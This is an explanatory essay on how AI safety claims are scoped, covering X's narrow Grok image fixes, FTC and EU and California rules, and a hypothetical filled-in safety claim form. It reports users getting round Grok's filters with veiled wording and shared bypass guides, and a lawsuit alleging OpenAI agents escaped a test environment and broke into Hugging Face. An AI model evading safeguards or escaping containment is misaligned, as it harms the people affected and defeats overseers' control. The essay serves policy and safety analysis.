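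X's safety team first responded on 3 January. It blamed users for their prompts and warned that it could suspend their accounts, but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On the night of 8 January (9 January in Europe), the Grok account began telling people that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, but The Verge found that anyone could still edit images for free with a button in X's app and on its website.

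On 14 January, X announced two wider measures. It said it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", and had blocked users from generating such pictures "via the Grok account and in Grok in X" in places where they are illegal.

| Date | What the company said | Routes covered | Routes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | It removes illegal content and suspends accounts | Posts and accounts on X | All four, since Grok itself did not change |
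| 8–9 January | Only paying subscribers can generate and edit images | The Grok account's replies | The editing button in X, the app and the website |
| 14 January, editing | The Grok account no longer edits real people into revealing clothing | The Grok account, in every country | The tools built into X, the app and the website |
| 14 January, generating | Users cannot generate such pictures where they are illegal | The Grok account and Grok in X, in some countries | The app and the website |

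Within two days, testers found that Grok still produced sexualized content through routes X's announcement had not covered. A researcher at AI Forensics told WIRED that Grok.com would still produce photorealistic nudity that Grok on X would not. The Guardian used the website to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, then posted a video on X. The announcement had mentioned only images, so the videos fell outside its stated scope both because they were videos and because they were made on the website.

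Nine Reuters reporters also gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another. In mid-January, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their 55 prompts, and in late January for 29 of 43. The second rate is lower, but the reporters used different prompts, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement.

### How the wording widened as others repeated it

X specified the routes in its announcement, but readers had to notice a couple of short phrases and know that "the Grok account", "Grok in X" and "Grok" were three different things. X also said the editing restriction "applies to all users, including paid subscribers", which sounds universal but meant all users of the Grok account.

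News outlets differed in how much of this they reported. The New York Times wrote that X would no longer let anyone prompt "Grok's X account" for such pictures, and The Washington Times (2026) referred to "the X version" of the chatbot. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) didn't specify a route in its headline or first sentence, but quoted X's narrower wording just below. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* described the editing limit accurately but reported that the second measure applied to Grok in general. Anyone who relied on the Bloomberg headline would have expected the app to refuse such requests.

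The tests on Grok.com did not contradict X's literal statement, but other reports may have. The Washington Times noted that people could apparently still edit pictures with the X version, and TechSpot mentioned reports that the restriction was easy to bypass. If the Grok account itself was still undressing people in pictures, X's statement was false within its own scope, at least for a while.

### xAI's response and the legal cases

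xAI answered Reuters's questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk wrote on 14 January that Grok had produced no naked images of minors that Musk knew of. This was a narrow denial, because many of the complaints concerned adults, or people in bikinis and underwear.

In June, WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok.com. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. According to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), users replaced explicit requests with veiled descriptions, and some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it.

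IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) focused on hosting the images, which is a separate failure from generating them. A company could block every new request and still leave old images online. But *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that users could still make new ones.

Regulators also ran into limits of scope. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. In February, it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of how the act treats chatbots. So neither X's announcement nor Ofcom's investigation covered the standalone app and website. The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January. By June, Canada's privacy commissioner had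 published preliminary findings that xAI might have broken federal privacy law by not building in safeguards from the start. The commissioner had also seen no evidence that the new restrictions worked.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over deepfakes of this kind. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November on several plaintiffs who allege that Grok made naked images from photographs of them as children. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints. InternetUA reports that this includes the Grok cases, while Clubic attributes all of it to Grok.

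### The American test for deception

These cases are mostly about the images. A regulator that wanted to act on the announcement itself would need a law about misleading statements. In the United States, the main one is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test in a 1983 policy statement:

- The company made a statement, or left something out, in a way that is likely to mislead.
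- It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company was addressing a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It looks at the overall impression and warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A developer that makes a broad claim in a summary cannot safely rely on an exception deep in its system card. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

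In 2012, the FTC published research on a window advertisement that promised savings of "up to 47%", and concluded that many people who read "up to" claims expect to get the maximum. Amazon's claim to block "up to 88%" of harmful content can be read the same way, although its business customers may be harder to mislead than homeowners.

Under this test, a case against X's announcement of 14 January would be uncertain. X named the routes, and it did not write Bloomberg's headline. But most people do not distinguish the Grok account from Grok, and X knew that its audience was worried about the images, not about one account. Materiality would also be difficult to show, because the people in the pictures were often not buying anything from xAI. The FTC would have to show that the announcement affected some other decision, such as whether to keep posting photographs on X.

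### Four companies that claimed too much

In November 2020, the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of misleading its customers about encryption. Since at least 2016, Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in a meeting hold the keys. But Zoom held the keys to most meetings on its own servers, so it could have read their contents. Zoom made the claim about all its meetings, but it was true only for those hosted through Connector, a product that customers ran on their own servers. The FTC also alleged that Zoom had kept some recordings unencrypted for up to 60 days, after telling customers that it stored them encrypted as soon as the meeting ended.

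Workado's claim did not hold for all the kinds of text it covered. The company said its detector identified AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, Workado had built the model for academic writing, and an independent test on general text found it right only 53% of the time. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time on average. A claim of 98% accuracy on academic writing might have been defensible if Workado had the evidence for it.

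Evolv sells security scanners to schools and stadiums. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. At one school, a student got a seven-inch knife past the scanner and used it to stab another student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a false alarm rate that the FTC put at 50%. The scanner could be set to catch more knives or to let students through quickly, but Evolv advertised both without saying which setting each claim applied to.

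IntelliVision advertised its face-recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the "millions of faces" it had advertised. The resulting order is the most useful of the four as a model for AI safety claims. Before IntelliVision makes claims about accuracy or bias, it must support them with competent testing and keep a record of the dates, methods and images used.

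None of the four companies paid a fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5, although it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. Zoom had to set up a security programme with outside assessments, and Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts. A company considering a broad safety claim may regard the risk of such consequences as modest.

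### Do the orders still stand?

All four orders still appear to be in force, but political support for AI cases has weakened. In 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), the first result came on 22 December 2025, when the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The agency rarely reopens an order without a request from the company.

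The reasons for that decision do not apply well to the other cases. An FTC official objected to condemning a technology because someone "potentially" could misuse it. According to Reed Smith, the commissioners who had opposed the original order pointed out that the complaint did not accuse Rytr itself of any material misrepresentation. The cases against Zoom, Workado, Evolv and IntelliVision, by contrast, concerned the companies' own statements. Fox Rothschild (2026) reads the reversal as a return to traditional definitions of deception, which would leave cases about exaggerated safety claims fairly strong.

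The orders against Zoom, IntelliVision and Workado last 20 years by default, so they should run into the 2040s. A federal court, not the FTC alone, issued the order against Evolv. The FTC could still revisit its own orders, because the White House asked for a review of all of them.

### What European law makes providers write down

The EU's AI Act requires some providers to describe scope before anyone complains. Its central term is "intended purpose", the use a provider intends for a system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". This purpose is determined from the provider's instructions for use, technical documentation, sales materials and promotional statements. Broad advertisements may therefore count toward the intended purpose even when the instructions are narrow.

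The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, the accuracy and security it showed in testing, and the circumstances that could change those results. The provider must also list in the technical documentation every form in which it offers the system, such as downloads and APIs. These duties cover most of what the Grok announcement left unclear.

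The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, and a general chatbot would not usually count as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The first date is for uses the act lists, such as hiring, and the second is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026, whatever the provider has claimed.

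Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document the model's intended tasks, its release date, how it is distributed, and the modality and format of its inputs and outputs. They must give this documentation to regulators on request, and a version of it to businesses that build on the model. Open-weight models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

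A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how providers of those most powerful models can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as xAI did, send the EU's AI Office a model report before release. The report must include the system prompt, describe each planned version and how its safeguards differ from the others, and explain under what foreseeable conditions the company's safety argument would no longer hold. Few other rules come so close to requiring a transfer argument. However, the code focuses on risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so a company could write a good report that barely mentions photos altered to undress people.

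Customers cannot read most of the disclosures made under the EU act. The act sends them to regulators, while California's law makes developers publish them (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

### What California's SB 53 asks for

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it does not apply to guardrail vendors or most companies that build apps. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires these developers to publish a "transparency report" on their websites whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, the supported languages, "the modalities of output", the intended uses, and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

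SB 53's wording leaves gaps that would have mattered in January. A developer can list "images" as an output without disclosing whether users can upload a photograph of a real person, as most people who misused Grok did. A restriction that exists only in one company's social network is arguably not "generally applicable", so the developer could leave it out. Even if the developer mentioned the restriction, SB 53 would not require it to identify the route the restriction covers.

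Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not specify which version, safeguards or settings those assessments must cover. These developers decide, in their own safety frameworks, when a change to a model is large enough to need a new report. Under Common Criteria, by contrast, the certification body decides whether a change is minor or major. An analysis for the California Assembly calls the bill's approach "very light-touch".

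SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and, for the larger developers, about how they follow their own frameworks. Catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

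The first public dispute under SB 53 was about which safeguards a model needed at release. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI said these safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If the framework had stated exactly when the safeguards applied, the two sides would have had less to dispute.

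| Rule | Path | Modality | Configuration | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC deception test | Only if leaving it out misleads | Only if leaving it out misleads | Only if leaving it out misleads | Nothing to file |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes, in the technical documentation | Partly, through details of input data | Yes, as conditions of use | Deployers get the instructions, regulators the rest |
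| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, as methods of distribution | Yes, inputs and outputs | No | Regulators and businesses that build on the model |
| Code of Practice model report | Partly, if safeguards differ between versions | Not separately | Yes, including the system prompt | The AI Office |
| SB 53 transparency report | No | Outputs only | No, apart from general restrictions | Everyone |
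| SB 53 ban on misleading statements | No | No | No | Nothing to file |

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case relies on public safety statements. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI "repeatedly assured users and the public" that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and secure test environments. The state calls these statements misleading to customers and the public.

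The state accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes them when it trains and experiments with models. A truthful claim about ChatGPT's safeguards would therefore be no defence if OpenAI had also promised strict control of its experiments. If OpenAI had described only its released products, the state would have to argue that the public reasonably took those statements to cover research as well. The exact wording of each assurance will matter a great deal, but the complaint's introduction mostly paraphrases the assurances.

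The deception claim comes under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. The complaint's title page cites this law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law is easier to use here because it covers more than statements about catastrophes and has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exemption. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so California could win it even if a court found all of OpenAI's statements accurate.

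*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) also reports an accusation of "deceptive safety claims". OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). That may be a fair point about the risk, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

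Florida had already sued OpenAI in June under its own consumer protection law. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarises the allegation that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. Florida is attacking a much broader claim than those in OpenAI's system cards. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT simply as "safe", Florida can offer almost any serious failure as evidence against it. California, by contrast, has to show what OpenAI promised about its test environments and how it fell short.

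## What should a scoped AI safety claim contain?

Six recent proposals would have developers write down what their safety results cover. They apply to different documents, from conference papers to audit reports, and each leaves something out. Common Criteria's security target includes many of the missing items, but it was designed for products that stay the same after testing. A one-page form could combine the useful parts, but someone other than the developer would have to set its minimum contents.

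### What the proposals ask for

A reader first needs to know which system the developer tested. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, by Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require a scope statement in papers that claim a powerful model is safe enough or adequately protected. The statement would cover the system, environment, components and uncertainty. For the system, authors would choose from specific options, such as a production configuration or a "refusal-relaxed checkpoint", a copy that refuses less so that testers can see what it can do. For the environment, they would say whether they tested offline, in the live service or in a protected copy of that service.

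In an invented example from the paper, researchers claim that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about weapons of mass destruction. Their scope statement discloses that they tested a launch candidate offline, with its safeguards off and no agent software around it. A confidential panel adds that the automated judge disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. Anyone planning to run the model as an agent would know from the scope statement that the result did not apply.

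Vishwarupe and colleagues deal with secrecy by limiting what authors may claim. Authors who cannot safely publish their prompts would show them to the panel. If that were also too dangerous, they could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a release was safe. The rule would apply only to a conference, so a developer could avoid it by publishing on its own website, where most system cards already appear.

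*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a checklist for how system cards report benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. A card can earn minimum or full credit on each item. It must state whether the developer tested the version it released and which safeguards were active. If the developer tested only another version, full credit requires an estimate of how the two differ in ability. This is in effect a transfer argument, although a brief description in words is enough. The card should also state what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Credit depends only on the reporting, so a poor test can earn full credit if the developer describes it well.

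*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows results for different configurations side by side, which neither proposal requires of developers. Its scorecard is a grid of safety properties and configurations. Each cell gives the change in the measured rate of safe answers compared with calling the model directly. A cell is green if the rate falls by no more than 2 percentage points, amber if it falls by 2 to 5 points, and red if it falls by more than 5. The scorecard also gives the number of cases it takes, on average, for a configuration to produce one extra failure.

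A grid makes it harder to hide one bad configuration in a good average. The colours can mislead, though, because they depend only on the estimate, and a small test can produce a green cell by luck. Gringras also wants auditors of agents to measure how many safety-critical instructions reach the last model calls in a chain. A warning in the first prompt can't guide those calls if the software drops it along the way.

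Open-weight models need a different kind of model card, since their developers do not control the final configuration. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. It found model cards for 498 and safety-specific fields for 376. The second figure may be too high, since the keywords included ordinary words such as "environment". More popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation.

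The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose has an entry for other models that influenced the one it covers, for instance by generating its training data. It has separate entries for how the model handles direct requests, reworded requests, role-play and long conversations. It also has a space for what the developer did not test, with boxes for tools, images and other languages. The card applies only to one release, and anyone who retrains the model is expected to test it again and update or replace the card. However, some of the boxes make it easy to overclaim. For example, a developer can tick "Refuses explicit self-harm instructions" without giving a rate or the settings.

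Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose making the system card a running record of known hazards, the guardrails against them and the fixes in each version. In their example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the problem a number, tightens a filter, adds a line to the system prompt and publishes version 1.3 of the card. A customer could then see that a test run the previous month predates the fix.

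The entry for version 1.2 in the same example is less reassuring because it gives no evidence for its claim that adjusting "model parameters to reduce latency" affected no safety components. The experiments on compressed models showed that a change made to save memory can alter refusals, so the card should have required a check. The card also makes naming the hosting platform optional, although customers need this information to tell which deployment path the card describes.

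The remaining question is how closely anyone outside the company has looked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with very rough estimates of the cost:

| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, mainly through an API, and relies heavily on the company's own statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
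| AAL-2 | Spends months reading internal documents, interviewing staff, repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the tested model is the deployed one | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitors the whole company for years, with full access to its models | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Verifies the company's activities continuously, in ways meant to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

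Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Unlike a higher Common Criteria level, a higher AAL means that the auditor examined more of the company as well as examining it more closely. But the level does not show which products the audit covered, so an audit report needs a separate scope section that lists each exclusion and the reason for it, such as a lack of time or a refusal of access. Readers need the reasons to distinguish a company that kept auditors away from its image filter from one that has no image product.

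### A security target for an AI deployment

A security target brings most of this information together in one document. Each of its parts has a rough equivalent in an AI deployment:

| Part of a security target | AI equivalent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TOE reference | Model snapshot, filter versions and deployment path | The October snapshot with version 7 filters, in the consumer app |
| TOE overview | A short summary for customers, including the main exclusions | "Covers the app but not customers' own tools" |
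| Physical scope | The components tested together | Weights, system prompt, classifiers and monitor |
| Logical scope | The safety functions claimed | Refusing weapons requests |
| Operational environment | Whatever the customer or reseller supplies | Databases, tools and extra prompts |
| Threats | Who attacks, what they want and how hard they try | A user who rewords a request ten times |
| Organisational policies | Rules that the deployment helps to enforce | A minimum age for users |
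| Assumptions | Conditions that customers must make true | A person approves every payment |
| Objectives | Who deals with each threat | The developer filters requests and the customer limits what tools can do |
| Functional requirements | Measurable behaviour | Harmful answers to under 2% of a defined set of requests |
| Assurance requirements | The tests and the access given to outsiders | A laboratory uses its own unpublished prompts |
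| Guidance | Instructions for reproducing the tested settings | The filter settings for each endpoint |
| Conformance claims | Any shared profile that the developer follows | A profile for consumer assistants |

The comparison works well for boundaries and exclusions, since AI developers could label untested features just as other vendors must, and it also works for assumptions. Developers already advise customers to have a person approve important actions, but this advice usually appears in a technical guide, separate from the safety results. If developers listed it as an assumption, customers would know that the results may not hold if they ignore it.

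Guidance and version numbers also carry over, but both need some extra work. AI companies publish plenty of setup instructions but seldom say which settings match those used in their safety tests. A version number would have to cover the prompts and filters as well as the weights.

Hosted AI services fit less well because they can change without the customer doing anything. The owner of a certified printer can usually decide when to install new firmware, but the provider of a hosted model can replace a filter overnight for everyone, and customers may have no way to keep the tested version. A dated snapshot solves only part of this problem if it fixes the weights while the filters keep changing.

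Hosting also changes who is responsible for the environment a system runs in. The buyer of a certified database has to lock the server room, whereas the provider of a hosted assistant runs the servers and most of the filters. The assistant's customers therefore have fewer conditions to meet, but they can check much less for themselves. The provider can also reject requests that combine settings it has not tested, which would be much harder for a company that sells software for customers to install.

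AI results are estimates, while many security requirements have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a product generates encryption keys of the required length. A model may refuse a request one day and answer it the next, so an AI requirement needs a rate, an error range and some measure of how often the judge grading the model's responses is wrong.

A laboratory can test a printer's functions one by one, but an AI assistant accepts any text, so testers can't list everything people might ask and have to work from a sample. The developer should explain how it chose the sample, and customers should remember that the sample is partly a guess about how people will behave.

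An AI safety claim should probably expire within months, or sooner if a working attack becomes public. Attackers' methods improve for every kind of product, but attacks on AI models can spread unusually fast. The EUCLEAK attack required physical access to a device, whereas a successful jailbreak may be a paragraph that anyone can paste.

### What would an AI protection profile fix?

An AI protection profile would specify the threats, assumptions and tests for one type of product, such as consumer assistants or agents that can spend money.

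A profile for consumer assistants could require results for every path and kind of input open to the public. It could forbid developers from assuming that attackers try only once, and set a maximum error range. It should also require developers to report how often the assistant refuses harmless requests.

It would be sensible to standardise the measurements before setting pass marks. Brundage and colleagues note that there are no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced AI systems, and warn that companies tend to optimise for whatever number becomes the target. A profile could reduce this problem by defining the types of request and how to sample them. Laboratories would keep the questions private and replace them regularly, and companies would have to promise not to train on them.

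Government AI institutes are better placed than developers to write the first draft. Developers know their systems best, but they would be tempted to leave out tests they expect their systems to fail. The institutes have already run a joint exercise in ten languages, which suggests they can agree on common tests, though they still need developers to give them access. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and a similar group could review the draft. Its job would be harder, because people who agree on what a developer should report may still disagree about what a product should withstand.

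Someone also has to require the profile. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI services, with especially strong rules for uses such as health and defence. They also propose an independent body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Purchasing rules could probably come sooner, since a health ministry can often change its contracts without waiting for a new regulator. These rules would protect users of free consumer apps less, because no large buyer negotiates for them.

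### A one-page claim, filled in

Larkspur is a hypothetical assistant that people can use in a consumer app, through two API endpoints or through a cloud reseller. Customers can connect tools through the Sessions endpoint but not the Simple endpoint. The developer wants to claim that Larkspur does not help people make chemical weapons.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline | In English-language tests in October 2026, the Larkspur app gave no usable help with 98.8% of typed requests about making chemical weapons. It did worse with images, and protection on the API was weaker. This claim does not cover tools that customers add. |
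| Version | Model snapshot of 5 October 2026, filters version 7, app system prompt version 12 |
| Configuration | Default filters and reasoning effort. The API endpoints and the reseller add no system prompt |
| Threat | A person with an ordinary account who tries each request once, in plain or reworded form |
| Test | 1,000 typed requests, 400 requests with images and 400 web-search tasks, from a private set chosen by an outside laboratory |
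| Scoring | An automated judge. Two chemists checked 200 answers and disagreed with it on four |
| Harmless requests refused | 15 of 500 ordinary chemistry questions (3%) |
| Customers must | Keep the default filters on and test any tools or prompts they add |
| Not covered | Other languages, audio, repeated attempts and higher reasoning effort |
| Expires | 31 January 2027, or earlier after a change that voids the claim |

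The form also needs a grid. The percentages below are rates of harmful answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Path | Typed requests | Requests with images | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Tested: 1.2% (0.7–2.1%) | Tested: 4.0% (2.5–6.4%) | Tested with built-in web search: 2.5% (1.4–4.5%) |
| Sessions API | Tested: 2.1% (1.4–3.2%) | Not covered: transfer check failed, with 26 harmful answers in 300 | Not covered: customers add their own tools |
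| Simple API | Transfer argument from the Sessions API | Not covered: no data | Not available |
| Cloud reseller | Transfer argument from the Sessions API | Not covered: no data | Not covered: no data |

Eleven of these combinations exist. The developer has tested four of them, has a transfer argument for two and does not cover the other five.

The developer argues that typed requests on the Simple API go through the same weights, and the same filters at the same thresholds, as on the Sessions API. It decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 2 percentage points in harmful answers, then ran 300 of the typed requests on the Simple API. Nine results differed from those on the Sessions API. Five had become harmful and four had become safe, a net rise of 0.3 points. The margin of error is 1.645 × √(0.03/300), or about 1.6 points, so the true change probably lies between a fall of 1.3 points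 and a rise of just under 2 points, which is barely within the limit.

The claim for the Simple API still has to be weaker than the one for the Sessions API. If the Sessions API's true rate of harmful answers were 3.2%, the top of its range, and the Simple API's rate were 2.0 points higher, the Simple API would give harmful answers to 5.2% of requests. The developer could reasonably claim about 95% protection for the Simple API, but not the 97.9% measured on the Sessions API.

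The same approach failed for images. On 300 requests with images, the app gave 12 harmful answers and the Sessions API gave 26, perhaps because the API lacks the app's system prompt. If the developer wrote only "not covered", readers would assume that it had no data, so the form should make developers publish the numbers from failed checks.

Different changes void different parts of the claim:

| Change | Results that no longer hold |
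|---|---|
| New weights, lower precision or new filter settings | All of them |
| New system prompt in the app | All results for the app |
| New tool in the app | All results for the app, since a model may refuse less when it can see a tool |
| The Sessions API result for typed requests lapses | That result and both transfer arguments based on it |
| The reseller changes its hosting software or adds a prompt | The result for the reseller |
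| Someone publishes an attack that works within the stated threat | Results for every path where it works |
| New prices or page design | None |

### Would it work in practice?

Developers with too many combinations to test can mark some "not covered" and concentrate their testing on the routes that carry the most traffic or risk. Larkspur's grid took 2,800 test runs and the three transfer checks took another 900, a small number compared with Gringras's study. Adding languages and levels of reasoning effort would soon make full coverage impossible, but the form does not require it. Outside audits are a heavier burden, since even AAL-1 could cost a small company more than it can afford.

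Publishing the gaps could also help attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that critics once said the same about open-source software, but its openness led to more scrutiny and faster repairs. They would publish the design, the test methods and the general hazards, but share attack prompts and filter thresholds only through trusted channels. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a programmer can often fix a bug in days, while a missing image filter might take months to build.

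The form gives some protection against attackers because "no data" does not reveal whether a filter is absent or untested. Attackers can still find weak routes by trial and error, as testers did within two days of X's announcement about Grok. A developer can give the most dangerous details to an independent body, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest, which then confirms in the system card that it has seen them. If a gap is too dangerous to disclose to customers, the developer should close the route until it has a fix.

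A developer can make a claim true by narrowing it until it covers very little. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let companies meet their commitments "in form but not in substance". Larkspur's claim has this weakness because it assumes one attempt per request, and a determined person would try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 1.2% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 11% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

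The form makes such choices visible but doesn't prevent them. Adding each combination's share of total use would let readers see if the tested combinations accounted for, say, only a tenth of it. Auditors should also be free to widen the scope when they find something worrying. Beyond that, only a profile or a demanding customer can force a developer to make a useful claim.

Most people will read only the headline, however good the form is. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that privacy notices and nutrition labels often fail to inform consumers, but argue that the readers of model cards are more technically skilled. That argument is more convincing for businesses that build on a model than for people who download an app. Larkspur's headline therefore includes its main exclusions, which makes it too long for an advertisement. If developers published the form as structured data,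 software could check the rest of it for business customers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe a similar system, which would block a product's release if its card listed a hazard with no information on how the developer was dealing with it.

The last objection is that the form would be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues expect the same of audits, and want certificates to name the version, safety configuration and deployment path and to lapse when these change in important ways. They admit that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would generate much of the card automatically for each new version. This would keep the version numbers right, but a new card that carried over last month's test results could make matters worse. The software should leave out any result that the change has voided until someone repeats the test.

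Larkspur's developer could also rerun 300 prompts every week on each of the six combinations it covers, or 1,800 in all. These tests would quickly reveal a broken filter, but they would probably miss a rise in harmful answers from 1.2% to 2%, because the expected number in 300 prompts would increase only from about four to six.
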